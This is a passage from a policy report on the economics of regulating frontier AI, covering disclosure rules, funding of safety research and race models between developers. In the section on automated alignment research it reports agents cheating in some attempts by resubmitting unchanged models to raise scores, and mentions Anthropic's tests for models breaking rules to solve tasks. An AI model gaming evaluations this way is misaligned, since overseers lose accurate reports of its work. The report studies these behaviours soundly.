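The best evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on what they publish about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for their disclosures on matters such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of a model after release. That edition was still current when Exame reported on it in October 2026.

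The index's average score was 40 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the fall in the average may come from changes to the index, which used new criteria in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

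The pattern in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that unravelling works mainly where customers ask for information. If it worked well in general, most companies would publish nearly everything their customers wanted to know. In the index, companies that sell to other businesses disclose more than companies that sell to consumers or to both. On the resources used to build a model, the four business suppliers earned around five times as many points on average as the other nine companies. A business may insist on answers before relying on a model, while someone who uses a free chatbot has little bargaining power. This is only a correlation among 13 companies, and IBM and the other business suppliers may differ from the rest in other ways.

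The companies closest to the frontier (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle for transparency. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is poor.

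The total score is a poor measure of what companies reveal about catastrophic risk, because it also covers matters such as data labour, energy use and usage policies. Companies disclose more about risk than the average suggests. Most publish the results of tests for capabilities and dangers, but they often describe their methods too briefly for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, and a model trained on the questions may score well without being any safer. An agency that required companies to publish risk test results would therefore mostly get results that are already public. It would add more by requiring enough detail, or enough outside access, to check those results.

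### Information for people who can act on it

Governments, insurers and courts can use information about risk that customers would ignore. A customer can only decide whether to buy, but a government may be able to require a safeguard, an insurer can charge more if the developer lacks it, and a court can make the developer pay damages.

Suppose ten developers each release a model. One model carries the 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the other nine are harmless. Each developer knows which kind it has, but the regulator does not. Requiring the safeguard for all ten models would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $500 million of expected harm, so the regulator would do better to require nothing. If developers have to report their test results, the regulator can require the safeguard for only the dangerous model, for a net gain of $400 million a year. The information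 is therefore worth up to $400 million a year, although reporting alone does not reduce the risk.

That value also depends on the quality of the tests and the regulator's power to act. If the tests detect a dangerous model only half the time, the reports are worth $200 million a year, so METR's difficulties reduce the value of disclosure to government too. A regulator that cannot require the safeguard benefits from knowing who needs it only if it can persuade the developer, warn others or take the evidence to Congress.

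An insurer needs the same facts and needs to trust them, because it can sensibly offer a discount only for a safeguard it can check. Mandatory insurance would therefore do little for safety without inspection rights or reliable reports.

Courts usually get their information late. A victim who claims negligence must show that the developer took too little care, and the best evidence may be an internal report that describes the danger and a safeguard the developer rejected. A duty to write such reports before release would preserve that evidence. Without that duty, a careful lawyer might advise the developer to write less down. Public safety commitments also help, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about its practices.

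Developers' employees also know things their employers would prefer to keep quiet. Anderljung and colleagues include whistleblower protection, along with disclosure and monitoring, among the ways to help regulators see how AI is being developed. Whistleblower protection is particularly useful when a company submits accurate but selective reports, because officials can ask only about what they have some reason to suspect.

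### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The federal government came close to creating a permanent channel of this kind. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that developers of the largest models and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). For developers, the threshold was a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company would have told BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. BIS would have asked about security during training, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

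BIS based the rule on the needs of the defence industry, under the Defense Production Act, and did not name a market failure. It wanted to know whether American companies were developing enough of these models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military products, and whether adversaries or terrorists could use them to make weapons. In a separate announcement, BIS described the purpose more broadly, as ensuring that the technology met strict standards for safety and reliability and had limited risk of misuse.

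Much of the need BIS describes is the government's need as a customer. A government that wants reliable software for its aircraft can ask for test results before it signs a contract, so OIRA might reasonably have asked why BIS needed a rule. The concern about weapons is different, because an attacker could use a model the government never bought. An agency that revived the rule would do better to base its statement of need on that concern and explain what it would do with a worrying result.

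The notice contained no benefit-cost analysis. BIS classified the rule as significant, but its cost was probably too low to make it economically significant, which would have required a full analysis. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on reports. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, far less than good information could be worth to a regulator with the power to act on it.

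The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and proposed annual ones. If a dangerous model appeared at a random time, the government would learn of it after six months on average with annual reports and after six weeks with quarterly ones. In the safeguard example, the extra four and a half months would add about $188 million of expected harm. Annual reports would save at most 3,750 hours, or $750,000 at the same rate. Quarterly reports would therefore be worth their cost if the chance of such a model appearing each year were more than about 1 in 250 and the government could have the safeguard installed as soon as it learned of the danger. BIS had no power to do that, which strengthens the Chamber's objection.

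A more serious weakness was that the rule relied on the companies' own accounts. BIS asked for the results of tests a company had run but did not require it to run any, so a company that avoided an awkward test would have had nothing to report. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel for employees and third parties to report too. That would have given BIS a way to learn about missing tests and selective answers.

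The rule would still have been a clear improvement on voluntary promises. According to LawAI's analysis of the proposal, those promises meant companies had to share only what they wanted, when they wanted. Under the rule, BIS would have chosen the questions, and companies that refused to answer could have faced civil or criminal penalties. LawAI expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them.

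BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order removed the main reason for one, although the Defense Production Act remained. A reporting requirement would be more durable in a statute, which only Congress can repeal, than in an executive order, which a new president can revoke on the first day in office.

### State and European disclosure laws

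California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. No customer could have learned about that last risk from a label. The law also protects whistleblowers.

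New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Faster reports help when other companies can still protect themselves from the same attack or fault, but they are less useful for a catastrophe that is over within hours.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that do not cooperate. A power to ask questions suits a technology that changes quickly because officials can follow up on a surprising answer without writing a new rule, though they still have to know what to ask.

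Outsiders cannot tell from any of this whether a company's reports are true. Audits can help them find out, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. But audits have their own lemons problem, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one, and outsiders cannot easily tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed to address this by having the state enrol AI auditors and collect complaints about their conduct.

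An early version of SB 813, another California bill from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This protection would give developers a strong reason to open their records to a certifier. But it would be dangerous if certifiers competed for business by requiring less, because a developer could then reduce the damages it expected to pay without reducing the risk.

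| Measure | Who gets the information | What they learn | What they can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce proposal | Federal government, in confidence | Plans, security, test results | Adjust defence policy and investment |
| SB 53 | Public and state officials | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | Penalise missing or false reports, compare conduct with promises |
| RAISE Act | Public and state officials | Safety plans, incidents | Penalise violations, warn others |
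| EU AI Act | European Commission | Answers and documents it requests | Demand changes, fine developers |
| SB 813, early version | Approved private certifier | Evidence offered for certification | Certify the model, which affects lawsuits |
| AB 1405 | State and users of audits | Who the auditors are, complaints about them | Avoid unreliable auditors |

A federal agency's baseline includes the state laws in force. SB 53 already requires most large American developers to publish safety plans, which federal officials can read, so a federal rule requiring the same documents would add little. A rule could add more by collecting material too sensitive to publish, or by sending the reports to officials who could compare them with intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon.

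### Security and trade secrets

The most useful facts about a dangerous model may also be the most dangerous to publish. If a tester finds a way around the safeguard, the developer and the regulator need to know exactly how it works, but an attacker could use the same details. In the example, publishing a method that defeats the safeguard completely a month before the developer can repair it would add about $42 million of expected harm. Reporting the method confidentially and publishing it after the repair avoids most of this harm and still lets other researchers learn from the failure.

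BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and proposed to keep it confidential under the Defense Production Act, which generally forbids publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. But this secrecy would have kept the reports from insurers, customers and researchers. The proposal would also have put the plans and security arrangements of up to 15 companies in one government database, an obvious target for foreign spies. An agency that proposes confidential reports should account for the cost of protecting them, and should not collect details it has no plan to use.

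Trade secrets are a weaker objection to disclosure about catastrophic risk than to transparency in general. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. A rival could learn much from the first two. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can help make a pathogen mainly needs the test results, the test method and a description of the safeguards, which reveal much less about how to build a competing product. The regulator may also need to know the amount of computing power to decide whether a rule applies, but it can keep that number confidential. Rivals can still learn from test results how far ahead a developer is, and may hurry as a result.

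A regulator could also publish its judgement without the evidence, for example by announcing that a model passed a specified test and that government testers confirmed the result. An insurer could use that to adjust a premium, and attackers and competitors would learn little from it. The public would have to trust the regulator instead of the developer, so the regulator would need enough expertise to run or check the test itself.

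## Safety research that no single developer has reason to fund

A regulator can run or check a safety test only if someone has already invented it. That work can take years, and once the inventor publishes the method, rival developers can use it without paying. Circular A-4 gives basic scientific research as an example of a public good, so an agency could easily classify this safety research as one. Writing a rule to address the problem would be harder, because the usual remedy is funding.

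### Why companies produce too little knowledge

Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies invest too little in basic research because much of the value of what they discover goes to other companies, sometimes in other industries.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes another problem, which arises in selling knowledge. A buyer cannot judge what a discovery is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. The inventor can keep it secret or charge for access, but either way some people go without knowledge they could have used at no extra cost to society.

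Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a society should provide more of a public good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits (what one more unit is worth to each of them) equals the marginal cost. With a sandwich, only the benefit to the person who eats it counts, but all developers can use the same research result, so their benefits are added together.

Suppose five developers could all use the work of a research team that costs $10 million a year, and each extra team is worth less than the one before.

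| Research team | Worth to each developer | Worth to all five | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $12 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Second | $6 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Third | $3 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Fourth | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |

The five developers should fund three teams between them. But a developer acting alone would fund only the first, and the other four would then fund none. The second and third teams would have produced a net gain of $25 million a year.

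Other research produces nothing unless it is fully funded. Suppose a result costs $300 million and is worth $80 million to each of the five developers. It is worth $400 million in total, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $220 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $60 million and comes out $20 million ahead. If only four split it, each of them gains $5 million while the fifth gains the full $80 million, so each developer would prefer that the other four pay.

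Samuelson's sum also includes the public's benefit from the research. Developers have a further reason to underinvest because they would not pay for most of the harm that the research prevents.

### Which safety research is public

Developers capture some of the benefit of work that makes their products reliable. A developer that stops its model from inventing court cases can charge law firms more for it, at least until competitors catch up.

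General methods for testing models or aligning them (getting them to behave as their developers intend) are closer to a public good, because they work on many companies' models. In an assessment of its own models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It then added tests, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that the model can solve it only by breaking the rules. Other developers can now try the same test on their own models, and Anthropic earns nothing when they do.

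A company can also keep a general safety finding secret, so its rivals must repeat the research or remain exposed to the danger. Security sometimes justifies secrecy, but otherwise it wastes knowledge that others could safely use.

Safety research shared only within a group is a club good, meaning that many people can use it at once but its provider can exclude others. Hay and Xie note that the 2023 draft of the Circular added this category. The 2003 text lacks it, so an agency would have to describe members-only research as a public good that too few people are allowed to use.

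### How much safety research there is

The most recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only two of the three conferences.

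*Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives a lower figure for a much larger body of work. ETO trained a classifier to find safety articles among those with English titles and abstracts, and it found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. Research on catastrophic risk is probably a much smaller share, because ETO defines safety very broadly. For example, the German engineering firm Robert Bosch has more safety articles than Nvidia in the company ranking on ETO's *AI safety* page.

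Neither count measures spending or includes unpublished work. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety*, which compares developers' publications, concedes that such counts may have little to do with what one wants to know. A paper may need anything from a laptop to a large computing cluster.

The topics of the conference papers give some support to the public-good diagnosis. The papers include 657 on interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and 457 on alignment training, but only 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities and nine on control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. Few customers would pay for work on the last two. But researchers often publish such work in reports and blog posts, which the count leaves out, so these topics may be less neglected than they appear.

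Most of the growth has come from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the project's list. Academics' careers depend on publishing, which gives them an incentive that companies lack. This makes the shortage smaller than a model with only profit-seeking developers would predict.

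Philanthropy is growing quickly too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses and sometimes overlap, lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest funder and forecasts that its donations will more than double in 2026. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025 and, judging from the totals on its website, about $177 million in the first half of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, roughly $29 million of it to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some of this money pays for training and policy work instead of research. Developers' own safety budgets may exceed all of this philanthropy, but they are mostly secret.

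A small share does not prove that safety research is underfunded. Samuelson's condition compares the value of the next project with its cost, and nobody knows whether the right share is 2 per cent or 20. Good projects that nobody funds would be better evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund chose its latest grantees from over 100 proposals. An agency could ask independent reviewers to score the rejected proposals, then check how many went ahead without the grant.

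### Grants and prizes

In the $300 million example, the government could pay for the whole project or give one developer just over $220 million, on condition that it publishes the result. The developer would cover the rest because the result is worth $80 million to it. But the government would not know that figure, and the developer would have a reason to understate it.

A grant pays for an attempt, so the funder has to pick a promising team. A prize instead pays only for success and leaves the choice of method open, but someone has to define success in advance. Defining it is feasible for a training method, which could be required to halve a model's failures on a hidden test, but much harder for the discovery of a danger that nobody has thought of. A small laboratory also may not be able to pay its staff until it wins.

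Funding also buys less research if too few people can do it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing that government struggles to recruit testing experts, who can easily earn more in industry (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A grant that only moves a researcher from one safety team to another adds little research, although it may make her findings public.

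### Government laboratories

The government can also do the research itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests frontier models. Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 spending agreement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for CAISI. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress urged appropriators to prioritize this work in 2027.

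Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's current budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what CAISI would require. Neenan (2026), in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027*, reports that Congress had not passed the 2027 spending bills by mid-November and that government funding was due to run out on 11 December.

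The extra $17 million would be worth spending if it cut the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 59,000. That is a small reduction, but there is no evidence on whether CAISI's work would achieve it.

CAISI's findings also have to reach the people who can use them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026. Taxpayers still pay for the tests, but other developers and researchers learn nothing from them. A statute that increased CAISI's budget would correct only part of the problem unless it also required CAISI to publish whatever it safely could.

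Governments can also free-ride on each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, according to Transformer, and recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. British taxpayers are paying to make American models safer, which gives Congress less reason to fund the same work.

### Consortia, sharing and levies

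Developers could pool their money. The five in the example could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them join. Each would then pay $60 million for a result worth $80 million, and none could enjoy the result by staying out. But any one of them could hold up the deal to demand better terms, and a sixth developer could still benefit from anything they published. (Antitrust law also limits some cooperation between rivals.)

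The AI Safety Fund, financed by developers and philanthropies, is a small version of this. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts it at over $10 million since late 2023, roughly a thousandth of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI alone projected for 2025.

Even a consortium that works well counts only its members' benefits. If the result cost $300 million and were worth $50 million to each of the five developers and $200 million to the public, the members would turn it down, although the total benefit would be $450 million. A government contribution of $60 million, far less than the full cost, would reduce each member's share to $48 million and make the project worthwhile for them.

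A government could instead require developers to share their safety findings. This would spread existing knowledge but could discourage new research. Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a method that will save it $20 million in repairs and bring in $60 million of extra sales while rivals lack it. If it must share the method immediately, it loses the extra sales and no longer has a reason to do the research. Patents are the usual compromise, since they require an inventor to publish in return for exclusive rights. But a rival that could not afford a licence might run a more dangerous model. Required sharing makes more sense for failures that developers discover in normal operation, because they will find those whether or not they have to share them.

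A levy would make every developer contribute. Because the levy's purpose is to raise money, the rate would not have to match each developer's risk, which nobody can measure. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, OpenAI would have owed $13 million on its projected 2025 revenue, more than CAISI's budget. American cattle producers pay a similar charge of $1 a head, which funds research and promotion. But Congress created that charge by statute, and an AI agency would need similar authority to impose a levy.

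### Why a safety rule is a poor substitute

Most of these remedies need an appropriation from Congress. If an agency proves that research is underfunded, it has a good case for a larger budget but not for imposing requirements on developers. In its budget presentation, NIST justifies CAISI's increase by citing American innovation, dominance over foreign competitors, and the testing of cyber, chemical and biological threats, without arguing that research is underfunded.

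A safety requirement can increase research without making the results public. Suppose a regulator bans any model that fails a certain test, passing is worth $350 million to each of five developers, and the research needed to pass costs $300 million. Each developer then has a reason to fund the research alone. If all five do so in secret, the industry spends $1.5 billion on knowledge that could have cost it $300 million.

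The rule would also create a market for safety methods, and an outside laboratory might do the research once and sell it to all five. This could work for software that a buyer can try before paying, but it would work less well for an idea that a buyer could copy after hearing it, the problem Arrow described. An agency could reduce the duplication by funding the research first and requiring its use later.

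### Research that developers already publish

Developers already give away a good deal of safety research. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes further studies, including one in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Publishing helps a company recruit researchers and earn trust, and many of its staff care about safety for its own sake.

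The theory allows for developers to fund some public research, so this is a strong objection only to the claim that they will fund none. In the example with research teams, one developer pays for the first team out of self-interest. The useful evidence would concern valuable projects, like the second and third teams, that developers considered and rejected because most of the benefit would go to others. An agency could ask developers for a list of these projects. The research that developers already publish belongs in the baseline.

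### Research that also makes models more capable

Some safety research helps developers build more capable products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, was partly a safety project and helped make chatbots commercially successful. Developers will pay for much of this work themselves, so a subsidy for it may only replace private money.

A subsidy for safety research could even increase the danger. If a new method halves the risk from each model but leads developers to release three times as many models, the total risk rises by half. Funders can reduce this problem by favouring work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, over general improvements in how well models follow instructions. The two kinds of work are often hard to tell apart, and a funder that refused everything with a commercial use would reject some of the best safety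 research.

### Cheaper research by machines

The cost of some safety research may be falling fast. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five public tests and rejected methods that significantly damaged its general abilities.

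According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial on an early version of Opus 4.8, a weaker Claude model closed 65 per cent of the gap in about 60 hours. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full safety training, reaches 72 per cent.

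Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips, while the human researchers in the study were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the maximum 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers made proposals. But the researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt, while the agents could see their scores and try again about 150 times. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average and the researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which sells the model they used.

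The study gives some direct evidence of the value of sharing. When the agents working on sycophancy could not read one another's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Without a review of published research, the share fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

Lower costs make the public-good problem smaller. If a research team cost $2.5 million instead of $10 million, one developer would fund three teams by itself and the efficient number would be four. The lost gain would fall from $25 million a year to $2.5 million a year.

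But the agents succeeded on faults that people already knew how to measure. They had no way to work on a danger that had no test, and training against only one test did not produce methods that worked more widely. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

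Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. They expect such unnoticed errors mainly in work that is hard to supervise, where no public test can settle whether a method succeeded. A developer might then release a more powerful model, wrongly believing it was safe.

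If AI systems can correct a known fault for a few thousand dollars, public money would be better spent on new tests and independent checks of the systems' work. Both would help every developer but have few paying customers.

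## Races between developers and the cost of caution

Public money can pay for a new safety test, but a developer may still skip the test if running it would let a rival release first. Circular A-4 does not list races as a market failure, so an agency that cited a race to justify regulation would have to show that the race causes one of the listed failures.

### Ordinary competition and market failure

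Suppose a developer spends two extra months testing a model and loses $200 million of profit to a faster rival. The developer is worse off, but the rival has gained the same amount and customers have a model two months sooner. Economists call a loss that reaches a company only through prices and sales a pecuniary externality. They don't count it as a market failure, because it moves money from one party to another without making society poorer. An agency that treated lost sales as a market failure would protect slow companies from fast ones. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives price wars as a similar case, since all the sellers would like to avoid one but customers gain from it.

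A race can be a market failure if it wastes research effort. Suppose the first developer to make a discovery earns $2 billion, and each attempt costs $350 million. Five developers with equal chances each expect to gain $50 million, so all five try. Together they spend $1.75 billion on a discovery that one of them could have made for $350 million. Each extra developer mostly takes chances away from the others, as an extra boat in a crowded fishery takes fish from the other boats, so this waste fits the Circular's category of common property resources. Competition may also bring the discovery sooner, which offsets some of the waste. But an agency could not use this argument to justify a safeguard, because a safeguard doesn't reduce duplicated research.

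The relevant argument for catastrophic risk is that haste raises the expected harm to people outside the race, which is an externality. An agency would have to show how much the race adds to the harm that developers would neglect even without a race.

### What full payment for harm would change

Suppose the $100 million safeguard also slows a developer's releases, and the developer loses $200 million of profit a year to a rival without the safeguard. The safeguard then costs the developer $300 million a year, but it costs society only $100 million because the rival gains the $200 million that the developer loses.

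If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, the safeguard would save it $500 million a year in expected damages, so it would install the safeguard despite losing customers. A rival that also had to pay in full would do the same, and neither would lose customers to the other. Full payment would therefore remove most of the problem. It would fail only if being ahead were worth more than $400 million a year, because each developer would then skip the safeguard whatever the other did.

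Other industries offer some support for this. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

A developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt could not pay for all the harm. A developer with only $50 billion to lose refuses the safeguard even without rivals, so ending the race would not change its decision. The race can change the decision of a developer with $300 billion to lose. The safeguard saves it an expected $150 million a year, which is enough to justify the purchase if it has no rivals, but not if the safeguard would also lose it more than $50 million in profit to competitors. An agency that blamed racing for missing safeguards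 would need to find developers in this position.

Making developers pay in full for the harm they cause also fails if a foreign rival is beyond the reach of US courts. American developers would take care, but the rival would not, and it might win some of their customers.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, showed how a race can wear away precautions even when the developers themselves suffer from a disaster. Their model works as follows:

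1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution costs it speed.
3. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it. After a disaster, every team gets 0. If a rival builds a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

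The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut raises the chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is μ/(ne), capped at 1.

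If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If both capabilities are public, the teams' safety choices depend on the size of the lead. At maximum enmity, the team behind abandons all precautions, and the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

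The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity and fewer teams make this race safer, but knowledge, surprisingly, makes it more dangerous. A team has little reason to gamble if it knows nothing about its position, but a very strong one if it knows a rival is just behind. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions, such as when μ and enmity are both 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

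These percentages depend on there being one prize, one winner and one moment of danger, so they are not forecasts. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that later entrants sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader. If so, companies gain less from a lead and have less reason to cut corners to get one.

The model does not include damages, but they are easy to add. Without them, two ignorant teams with maximum enmity and μ = 1 face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If the winner had to pay damages equal to the value of the prize whenever it caused a disaster, both teams would choose full safety. As in the safeguard arithmetic, a developer that expects to pay enough for harm has little reason to win by being careless.

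### When a small lead decides the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption for two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in performance and on m, which measures how decisive that gap is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 52 per cent of the time at m = 1 and about 65 per cent at m = 6. As m rises without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

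Public information has two opposite effects, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so the first effect is larger and public information is safer than private information. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous.

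They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet Union claimed without proof that it was mass-producing missiles. American officials believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public proof of a close race had a similar effect when the launch of Sputnik led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent. The researchers chose these cases to fit their theory, so the cases illustrate the model better than they test it.

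Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. But if a regulator published only whether each developer met the safety requirements, rivals would learn that the others were being careful without learning how far along they were.

### Two games with different remedies

Suppose the danger comes from attackers, who will use whichever model lacks the safeguard. With two developers, the annual chance of catastrophe falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 only if both install it. Each developer would lose $300 billion in a catastrophe, regardless of whose model caused it. If both install the safeguard, each developer's expected losses therefore fall by $150 million a year, a net gain of $50 million after the safeguard's $100 million cost. A developer that skips the safeguard while its rival installs it avoids that cost and takes some of the rival's profit.

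The tables show one developer's annual gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with the result if both skip. The rival faces the same choices. In this table, the careless developer takes $80 million from the careful one:

| | Rival installs | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer installs | 50 | −180 |
| Developer skips | 80 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by skipping, whatever its rival does, so both skip and get nothing, although each would get $50 million if neither skipped. Promises not to skip do not help, because each developer would break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep it.

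If the careless developer takes only $20 million, the game changes:

| | Rival installs | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer installs | 50 | −120 |
| Developer skips | 20 | 0 |

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each developer now prefers to install the safeguard if the other does, and to skip it if the other skips. Both outcomes are stable, so the fear that the other will skip can be enough to keep both developers from installing it. A developer should install only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will. Inspections that show each developer what its rival is doing could solve the problem without penalties.

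In the prisoner's dilemma, a regulator has to change the payoffs. A fine of more than $30 million a year for skipping installation would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which inspections could then be enough to get both developers to install. A fine of more than $180 million would make installing the better choice whatever the rival did.

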